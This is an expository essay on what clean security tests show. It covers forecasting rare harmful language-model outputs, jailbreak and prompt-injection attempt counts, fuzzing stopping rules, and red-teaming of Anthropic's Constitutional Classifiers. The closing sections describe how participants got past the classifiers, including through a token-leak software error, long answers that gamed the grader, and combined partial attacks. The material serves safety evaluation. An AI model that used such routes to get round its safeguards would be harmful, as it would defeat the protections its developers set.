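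Finally, the rule of three assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may be more likely to succeed on the thousandth attempt than on the first. A long run of early failures therefore does not bound the success rate of later attempts.

One way to make the rule apply again is to count whole campaigns instead of attempts. Suppose an evaluator picks 30 people at random from a pool of professional red-teamers, gives each a week alone with the verifier, and none succeeds. Each person counts as one trial, however many hours or attempts they use. The rule then gives a ceiling of about 10% on the share of people in that pool who would succeed within a week. Lowering the ceiling to 1% would take about 300 failed campaigns, and it would still not cover attackers with more time or different skills.

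### Forecasting failures from near misses

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a model that refuses once may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to get more information from a test that finds no unwanted behaviour. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries can both produce refusals in a test even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other has one of one in a billion.

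Their forecast relies on how the worst queries get worse as a sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, Q(n) lies on a straight line after this transformation:

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)\approx \alpha\ln n+\beta$$

The method fits a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extends it to larger n. The assumption that the transformed tail is straight comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions, and for the Gumbel family the transformed tail is a straight line.

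In practice, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of Q(n) by a constant factor. Suppose the first two rows below come from a test of 1,000 queries. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, a reduction of a quarter, and the remaining rows continue the pattern:

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
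| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

From this line, Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. This last chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to work, because small chances add up.

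The forecasts were checked on queries written by a language model, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Between 100 and 1,000 of the queries stood in for the test, and up to 90,000 others stood in for the deployment. The targets were four Claude models from 2024, two of them base models without safety training. Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so most experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, calculated directly from the model's output probabilities.

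| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one bad answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50. The baseline fits a curve to all the test queries instead of only the worst ones. The tail method's forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors pulls up the average. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

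A smaller experiment was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The errors were probably smaller partly because only fairly large probabilities show up in a few hundred answers.

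These results show that a clean test can contain useful warnings, but a forecast can be wrong by a large factor. The deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas public chatbots answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to that scale, but nobody has tested this.

The line can also miss another kind of weakness. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works, and the other queries give no hint of it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the trick, while a deployment of 90,000 has an 83% chance. A forecast based on the ten worst queries in the test would usually be reassuring but badly wrong. Software testers have a related problem with program paths their tests haven't reached.

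Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They didn't test what happens when the source changes, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt. If users start asking different questions, or attackers learn from refusals, the line fitted to the old queries may not describe the tail of the new ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from a small public trial and updating the forecast during deployment. This should help with gradual changes in ordinary use, but it would be too slow for an attacker who finds a new trick and uses it the same day.

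### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Measuring the elicitation probabilities for such a forecast takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced it with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it.

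Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who takes 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If the less safe version answers harmfully half the time, 500 samples from it contain about 250 harmful answers. If each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, it gets a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the less safe version to stay close to the original. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

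They also sampled repeatedly from five small open models that looked safe, giving them 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak, and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

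The right-hand column may be too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests that a model always refuses will have at least one answer flagged as harmful after 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and at this scale even a very accurate judge's errors could account for much of the increase.

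Their work also indicates how much changing the queries could matter. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about five in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the worst rewording. For another, to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%. Nobody could check the smallest estimates by ordinary sampling, but the larger shifts show that a low probability for one wording does not bound the probability for others.

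Angell and colleagues then used a random 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because the split almost certainly put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

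### How many attempts does the attacker get?

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 10% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A developer who reports only the 1% rate leaves out the higher chance of success for an attacker who can make 100 attempts.

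The per-attempt success rate and the number of attempts may not be enough to bound the risk, because the rate is usually an average over many test cases. Suppose an evaluator reports that 1% of attempts succeeded across 100 test cases. Attacks might succeed 1% of the time on every case, or they might succeed every time on one case and never on the other 99.

| Attempts per case | Cases broken if all have a 1% rate | Cases broken if one always breaks |
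|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% |

OpenAI's lowest average success rate for indirect prompt injections against GPT-5.6 was 2.94% of attempts. That average isn't enough to tell us how many failed attempts would bound the risk, because the successes could be spread evenly across scenarios or concentrated in a few. If every scenario had that rate, 30 independent attempts on each would break about 59% of them. If the successes all came from a few scenarios that break every time, 30 attempts on each would break only about 3%.

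Real attacks can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. Repeating an identical attack doesn't raise the chance of success if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, while an attacker who learns from each reply may succeed sooner than one making independent attempts. The safest approach is to measure the share of test cases broken after one, ten and 100 attempts, and to report whether attackers could see the replies. The developer also needs to know what limits the number of attempts in practice. If a service locks an account after ten refused requests, the ten-attempt figure is the relevant one only if attackers can't open more accounts.

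## When can a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing new be stopped?

Software testers can make far more attempts than people who test chatbots. A program that opens image files has to reject malformed ones safely, and a fuzzer can test this with a hundred million generated files a day. New findings usually become rarer as a campaign goes on. When they stop, the program may have few flaws left, or the fuzzer may be unable to reach the flaws that remain.

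Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the program each input runs. A typical one works like this:

1. The tester supplies some ordinary files, called seeds.
2. The fuzzer copies a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping bits or deleting a block.
3. It runs the program on the mutated file and records which code ran.
4. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed.
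5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file for the tester.

Keeping new seeds lets the fuzzer reach deeper into a program. A random file rarely passes ten checks in a row, but once a file has passed the first check, the fuzzer can mutate it until a copy passes the second.

The crash is the oracle. Some memory errors don't crash a program by themselves, so testers often add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it misuses memory.

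*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual security researchers decided both from experience.

### Counting paths like species

An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest has a similar problem, since a week's catch will contain the common species and miss many rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, treating each input as an insect and the path it takes through the program as its species. The paper's main hypothesis is that the rare paths a fuzzer has found contain almost all the available information about the paths it hasn't found.

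The simplest estimate is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about:

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

With five such paths in 100 million inputs, the chance is 5 in 100 million, or one new path for every 20 million inputs.

To see why this works, suppose we held one input back until the end of the campaign. Its path would then be new to the fuzzer only if no other input had taken it, which is true of five of the 100 million inputs. If the next input is like the others, it should have about the same chance of taking a new path.

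Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. It found no crashes, and the first day went like this:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,100 |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
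| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

The time since the last new path is a poor guide to when to stop, because it depends on when a single input happened to find one. A tester who looked only at that time might have stopped after 12 hours and continued after 24, even though new paths were turning up about nine times as often at 12 hours as at 24.

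The last row uses Chao1, another estimate from ecology. If f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice, the number of unseen paths is about f₁²/(2f₂). That gives 1,427 unseen paths at 12 hours and 107 at 24 hours.

The 24-hour estimate was too low. It implied about 5,200 paths in total, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so after a day it had found at most 95% of the reachable paths, not the estimated 98%. The 12-hour estimate of about 6,400 paths now looks too high, since the formula gave 5,408 at the end of the week.

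### What residual risk leaves out

Böhme defines residual risk as the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability when no earlier input has. Any input that crashed the program would count as a new species, so the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on this risk.

Residual risk is not the probability that the program contains a flaw. It applies to one input from one fuzzer, and attackers can run many inputs. If the risk is at most 5 in 100 million, an attacker who runs another 100 million inputs might still find up to about five new paths, any of which could lead to a crash. (The rule of three gives a slightly lower ceiling on the crash rate in the same campaign, 3 in 100 million, but it doesn't show whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code.)

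The estimate also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can produce and errors that the oracle can recognise. Böhme gives the example of an Android app that fails when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find this flaw, but the estimated risk can still fall towards zero. A low estimate is therefore reassuring about attackers with a similar fuzzer and similar resources, but provides little evidence about anyone else.

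Even for the same fuzzer, the estimate can be wrong, because it assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. This holds for a simple fuzzer that ignores what the program does, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes that distribution whenever it adds a seed, and one new seed can let it reach a large area of code. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula forecast 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

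Adding seeds can also make the risk look too low. After the fuzzer finds a new path, it mutates the file that took it, and many of the mutated files take the same path. Soon the path no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimate falls even though the fuzzer has barely explored the code around it.

These errors seem to shrink as a campaign gets longer. Eight of Böhme's eleven coverage forecasts for libjpeg-turbo were within one percentage point, and the other three came from the first ten minutes. In tests on six programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, Böhme also found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But a fuzzer can always reach new code late in a campaign, which would make an earlier estimate look far too optimistic.

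### Comparing stopping rules

The libjpeg-turbo campaign shows how much the choice of rule matters. The thresholds below are only examples:

| Stop when | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours have passed | Continue | Stop |
| No new path has appeared for 15 minutes | Stop | Continue |
| The chance of a new path is below one in a million | Continue | Stop |
| At least as many paths have been seen twice as once | Continue | Continue |

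AFL found about 300 more paths in the following six days, so the last rule correctly indicated that there was more to find. None of those paths led to a crash, so stopping after a day would not have missed any vulnerability that the longer campaign found.

A fixed time limit, like a fixed number of training epochs, ignores how much progress is being made. Some campaigns stop finding anything new within hours while others continue to for days, so the same limit wastes time on one program and is too short for another.

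Stopping when coverage levels off adapts the length of the campaign to the program, but the curve may be flat only because the fuzzer is stuck at a difficult check. Anyone who had stopped on a plateau just before the jump in coverage between 10 and 15 minutes would have missed it. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called Green Fuzzing, which checks for a plateau only in code that might be vulnerable. This saves effort on harmless code but relies on someone correctly identifying the dangerous parts.

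Discovery probability is more informative because the tester can use it to estimate how much work the next discovery will take. After 24 hours, AFL needed about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes, to find each new path. The tester still has to decide whether another path justifies that work, and the discovery probability at which to stop should be much lower for a pacemaker than for a photo viewer.

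The rule that compares the number of paths seen once with the number seen twice needs no threshold. Early in a campaign, most rare paths have turned up only once. As the fuzzer keeps running, it reaches them again, and fewer new ones replace them. When the two counts are equal, Chao1 estimates the number of unseen paths as half of either count. With 40 paths seen once and 40 seen twice, about 20 would remain, so even this rule can stop a campaign before the fuzzer has found every path.

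*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which this rule reliably signaled when to stop, even though early estimates of total coverage were inaccurate. For each piece of code, that research counted the time intervals in which fuzzing reached it rather than the inputs that reached it, so the table above applies the rule only loosely. The 2025 paper lists checking the rule as future work.

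Liyanage and colleagues' own study is a plan to test the coverage estimates, and it contains no results. Nobody knows how much of a large program is reachable, so they propose to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, with some code that no input can reach, and thus know the reachable amount in advance. They would fuzz each program 100 times for at least 24 hours and check whether the true amount falls within the 90% confidence intervals of 12 estimators.

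They also plan a check that works on real programs. An estimate of reachable code shouldn't depend on whether the tester groups the data into 15-minute or 60-minute intervals, so an estimator that gives clearly different answers for the two is unreliable. Similar estimators have already failed this kind of check in a related task, which is a reason to treat estimates of reachable code as rough guidance for now.

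### Old flaws in well-tested code

A good stopping rule shows when one fuzzer has little left to find, but another search method may still find a great deal. Since 2024, for example, language models that read source code have found many bugs that fuzzers had missed.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tools had run the faulty code five million times without exposing the flaw. They can miss a flaw like this because running a line of code tests it only with the values it receives. Suppose a line fails only when a 32-bit number has one particular value. Five million random values have about a 0.1% chance of including it, but a coverage tool marks the line as tested after the first run. Someone who reads the line might notice the problem immediately.

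Other cases have different explanations:

- **The test never passed the right inputs.** A fuzzer needs a small program, called a fuzz target, that passes its inputs to the code under test. Google (2024) had a language model write new targets and found a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades. It thinks that the existing human-written targets could not have exposed it. New targets also exposed a flaw in a function of the cJSON library that already had a target of its own.
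- **The usual tools had missed it.** Project Zero (2024), a security research team at Google, described a vulnerability that a language-model system called BigSleep found in the SQLite database. Google's public fuzzing service and SQLite's own tests had both missed it. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes similar finds by Claude Opus 4.6, including a flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files.
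- **It had survived for decades in widely used code.** According to Crosley, in *When Your Agent Finds a Vulnerability*, Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code to search the Linux kernel and found a remotely exploitable flaw that dated from March 2003, along with at least four others.

These cases prove that a program can have serious flaws even after a long period of fuzzing has found nothing. They don't show how often this happens, because people rarely report a search that finds nothing in a well-tested program.

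Mythos Preview's results were more modest for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. It reported five vulnerabilities, and the maintainer confirmed one. Earlier testing had missed that one, but counting the reports without checking them would have overstated the result fivefold. Unlike a fuzzer's crash, which the tester can reproduce, a model's report is a claim that someone has to investigate.

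### What two searches have in common

The best direct comparison comes from V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Google regularly searches new V8 code with Fuzzilli, a specialised fuzzer, and with BigSleep, the system that found the SQLite vulnerability. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares what the two tools reported between April and September 2026.

| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
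|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| The same, without duplicates, intended behaviour or reports that led to no fix | 37 | 45 |

Each way of counting changes which tool is ahead. Groß prefers the last row and calls it roughly a tie.

Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß notes that this method tends to underestimate overlap, and one likely reason is that developers fix a flaw after the first report, so the other tool can no longer find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Project Zero put the overlap at about 60%. By either figure, stopping once one tool was finding nothing new would have left many vulnerabilities that the other could find.

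The overlap can also be used to estimate how many flaws both tools missed. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish, of which ten have marks. One fish in five has a mark, so the first catch was probably a fifth of the lake's population, which must be about 500. In general, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ items and have m in common, the estimated total is:

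$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The smaller the overlap, the more remains. For V8, if the overlap is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities that either tool found, the calculation looks like this:

| Overlap | Found by both | Distinct vulnerabilities found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 16 | 66 | 104 | 38 |
| About 60% | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |

The same pair of searches could therefore mean that the tools missed three vulnerabilities or 38. The 60% figure also comes from a different set of vulnerabilities, so the second row is only an illustration.

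### Why the fish method may fail

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing for two reasons. One is that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. People can disagree about what counts as one fix, so asking whether one fix would remove both crashes doesn't always settle the question. In an example from Groß, Google's system probably filed the same V8 bug twice because the crash records differed slightly. Every missed match lowers the overlap between the sets of bugs found and raises the estimate of how many vulnerabilities exist.

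Spring also objects that the formula requires the two searches to be independent. Suppose a program has 50 shallow flaws and 50 deep ones, and two similar fuzzers each find 40 of the shallow flaws and none of the deep ones. If chance decides which shallow flaws each fuzzer finds, they will have about 32 in common and will have found about 48 different flaws between them. The formula estimates a total of about 50, which implies that only about two flaws remain, when the true number is about 52.

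When searchers have different strengths, the formula instead overestimates how many flaws remain. Suppose a fuzzer finds 40 of the shallow flaws and five of the deep ones, while a language model does the reverse. They will have about eight in common, so the formula gives a total of 253 and implies that 171 flaws remain, when the true number is 18. Groß concludes that fuzzing and language models are complementary, which suggests that the formula overestimates what remains in V8, although flaws that neither tool can find would have the opposite effect.

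V8 also differs from a lake because its population of flaws keeps changing. Developers add code with new flaws and remove the flaws they know about, and both tools concentrate on the new code. And if two searches of a program both find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

Spring goes further and argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited, so fuzzing provides little or no evidence about how many remain. The argument relies on a theorem that no general procedure can predict what every possible program will do. The theorem rules out a method that lists every vulnerability in every program, but it doesn't show that a particular program always has another one.

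Böhme's more limited claim can hold even if Spring is right about the number of flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws, and each is triggered by one random input in a trillion, the risk per random input is only one in a billion. A Good-Turing estimate of that risk would correctly be low, but an attacker who can read the code may need only one of the 1,000 flaws.

Different language models can also find different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one.

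On average, each model found about 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%. If the issues are real, a single model's search had a detection power of at most about 39%, since all three may have missed others. A version of Chao's formula for three searches suggests that at least another 167 remain. That number is probably too high, because some of the 121 may be false alarms, which different models are unlikely to share. The low overlap makes a clean report from one run of one model weak evidence, but it doesn't prove that the models have different abilities, since two runs of a single model might also disagree a good deal.

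### Bugs that cause no crash

A fuzzer that relies on crashes can trigger a bug and still record no problem. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2, for example, hasn't crashed. According to a lecture from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, most bugs in most programs don't cause crashes. A verifier's most important kind of failure, such as accepting a forged signature, may not cause one either.

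Searches by language models have often focused on crashes too. In earlier work, Anthropic looked mainly for memory errors because they are easy to confirm. Its *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) turns to logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. These rules, called invariants, are often only implicit in the code, so nobody has written down what the oracle should check.

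The study used Claude Mythos 5 to test four methods on 21 known logic bugs from four programs. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the researchers already had the corrected version of each program. They counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently. The model didn't see the corrections. In half of the trials, the model had to infer the invariant from the code, and in the other half the researchers supplied it.

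| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that reach a chosen state | 0 | 2 confirmed |

In the last case, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them.

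Given only the code, fuzzing found none of the 21 bugs, so a fuzzing campaign that found nothing would have been almost no evidence that these programs were free of logic bugs. Code review found nearly twice as many bugs with the invariant as without it, which suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing what the program should do. Someone searching new code has neither the invariant nor a corrected version to compare the code with.

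The power of code review also depends heavily on the model. From code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. If these rates apply to a new program with a 10% prior chance of having no logic bugs, a clean review by Sonnet 4.5 would raise that chance to about 10.4%, and one by Mythos 5.2 would raise it to 28%. These figures may be too high, because the bugs became public between 2016 and 2026 and the models' training data may have included some of them.

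In a separate search, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip-security project Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel.

Testers can sometimes build the missing oracle. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends comparing a fast program with a slow, simple one that should give the same answers. A commenter's fuzzer had missed a bug in Rust's regular-expression library because it had no such oracle. matklad wrote a fuzzer that found that bug and another one, but he admits this is weak evidence of the method's power because he knew which bug he was looking for. He also advises testers to treat every missed bug as a bug in the fuzzer, and to improve the fuzzer before fixing the program. Anthropic has built an agent that reads a program's comments and documentation, works out properties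 the code should have, and writes tests for them. These tests can catch a wrong answer that causes no crash, if the agent has understood the program correctly.

Comparing two runs of the same program can also provide an oracle. If a password check takes longer for one secret than for another, an attacker may be able to learn about the secret from the delay. Baez and colleagues fuzzed for such differences and forecast how large they would become with more fuzzing. They used extreme-value theory, which Jones and colleagues applied to language models. The tester can stop when the forecast shows little further increase.

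In one example, the largest difference in the first 3,226 runs was 69 instructions. The forecast maximum for the next 20,000 runs was 73 (95% interval 48 to 99), and the actual maximum was 96. But the forecast for the next 1,000 runs was only 43 (interval 36 to 50), although the fuzzer had already found a difference of 69 and went on to find one of 84. A tester who used the 1,000-run forecast would have stopped too early. Baez and colleagues ultimately recommend a different distribution from the one behind these forecasts, and they report that their method generally overestimates the maximum.

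## What does a red-teaming exercise without a successful jailbreak show?

If nobody breaks the system in a red-teaming exercise, the value of that result depends on the organisers' choices, including whom they recruited, what prizes they offered and how they defined success. An exercise with human testers also usually has an end date, whereas a fuzzer can run for as long as someone pays for the computer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that organisers should answer, such as which version of the model they are testing, who the testers are, whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's, and whether there is a time limit.

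Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good case because Anthropic has tested several versions and published the successful jailbreaks as well as the tests that found none. The classifiers are separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes rules, called the constitution, about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A language model then generates examples of both, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off partway.

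### The terms of the first campaign

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month test on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers, answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours". None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak.

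| What the organisers fixed | In this campaign | What the clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The classifiers | Faults in the software around them |
| Success | One report answers all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | Answers to some of the questions |
| Access | Prompts, a description of the design, and feedback on one submission | Attackers who can study each part separately |
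| Skill | Newcomers, academics and experienced red-teamers | Specialist teams with their own tools |
| Incentive | Up to $15,000 per report | Attackers with more to gain |
| Time | Two months, or about 26 hours per active participant | Attacks that take one person longer |

The result depended on treating the output classifier, rather than the whole system, as the target. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had flagged the answers correctly, although a real attacker would still have received them.

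The time each person spends also matters. One universal jailbreak of a later version took its finder 100 hours, and people who each stop after 26 hours could easily miss an attack like that, however many hours they spend in total.

Counting attempts can also overstate how hard people tried. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the participants' queries and gave them to a version of the model with no safety training. Only about 16% produced an answer that met the half-detail standard, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. The other 84% failed even without safeguards, so their failure against the classifiers is no evidence that the classifiers work.

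### Does a jailbreak have to be universal?

Sharma and colleagues chose this criterion because they were worried about non-experts, who would need detailed and correct help at nearly every step of making a weapon. If an attacker gets a usable answer 60% of the time and needs ten in a row, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues also use 60% in their illustrative model, because the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions.

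The programmer Simon Willison (2025) disagreed with the criterion in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the research. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap.

By that standard, the campaign found many attacks. Nine reports answered more than six questions in at least half the detail. At that level of detail, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. Together, the participants answered all ten questions, so an attacker who collected their methods wouldn't have needed a universal one. The 0.6% calculation doesn't account for this, because it assumes that an attacker who gets stuck on one step can't try somebody else's method.

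Some of these partial successes were probably harmless. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Willison's objection still seems right to me about reporting, if not about risk. A developer should publish both how many questions the best single strategy got answered and how many at least one participant got answered.

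### Refusals and the public trial

A red-teaming exercise that finds no jailbreak means little without the refusal rate, because a classifier that refused everything would also pass. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a revised version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

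Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model from 3 to 10 February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got through all eight. On the sixth and seventh days four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. If Anthropic had planned a five-day trial, it would have reported that nobody succeeded. The incentive also changed during the trial, because Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days after the start.

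Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 people who got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours in total. But 13,960 people tried the demo, for a combined total of more than 10,000 hours. The share who found a universal jailbreak was either one in 339 or one in about 14,000, depending on which group is the denominator.

If universal jailbreaks turn up once every 3,700 hours on average, as the trial suggests, the earlier campaign of 4,720 hours had a 28% chance of finding none. The prototype may therefore have been no more robust than the system that was jailbroken in the trial. The rate is only a rough estimate, because it is based on a single success.

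The demo was easier to attack than a real service in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that some answers looked harmless unless read alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with classifiers that read the two together. They tested four designs through bounties with eight questions, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail. This partly meets Willison's objection, since an attack no longer has to answer every question to count.

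| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The production version first checks the chatbot's own internal activity, which takes almost no computation, and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, so its record doesn't come from refusing everything. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it.

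The last row looks like steady progress, but it depends on a single discovery. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would be a 12% chance of finding at most one. At the third design's rate, that chance would be 48%. So there is some evidence that the production version is stronger than the oldest design, and almost none that it is stronger than the third. (Both figures treat discoveries as independent.)

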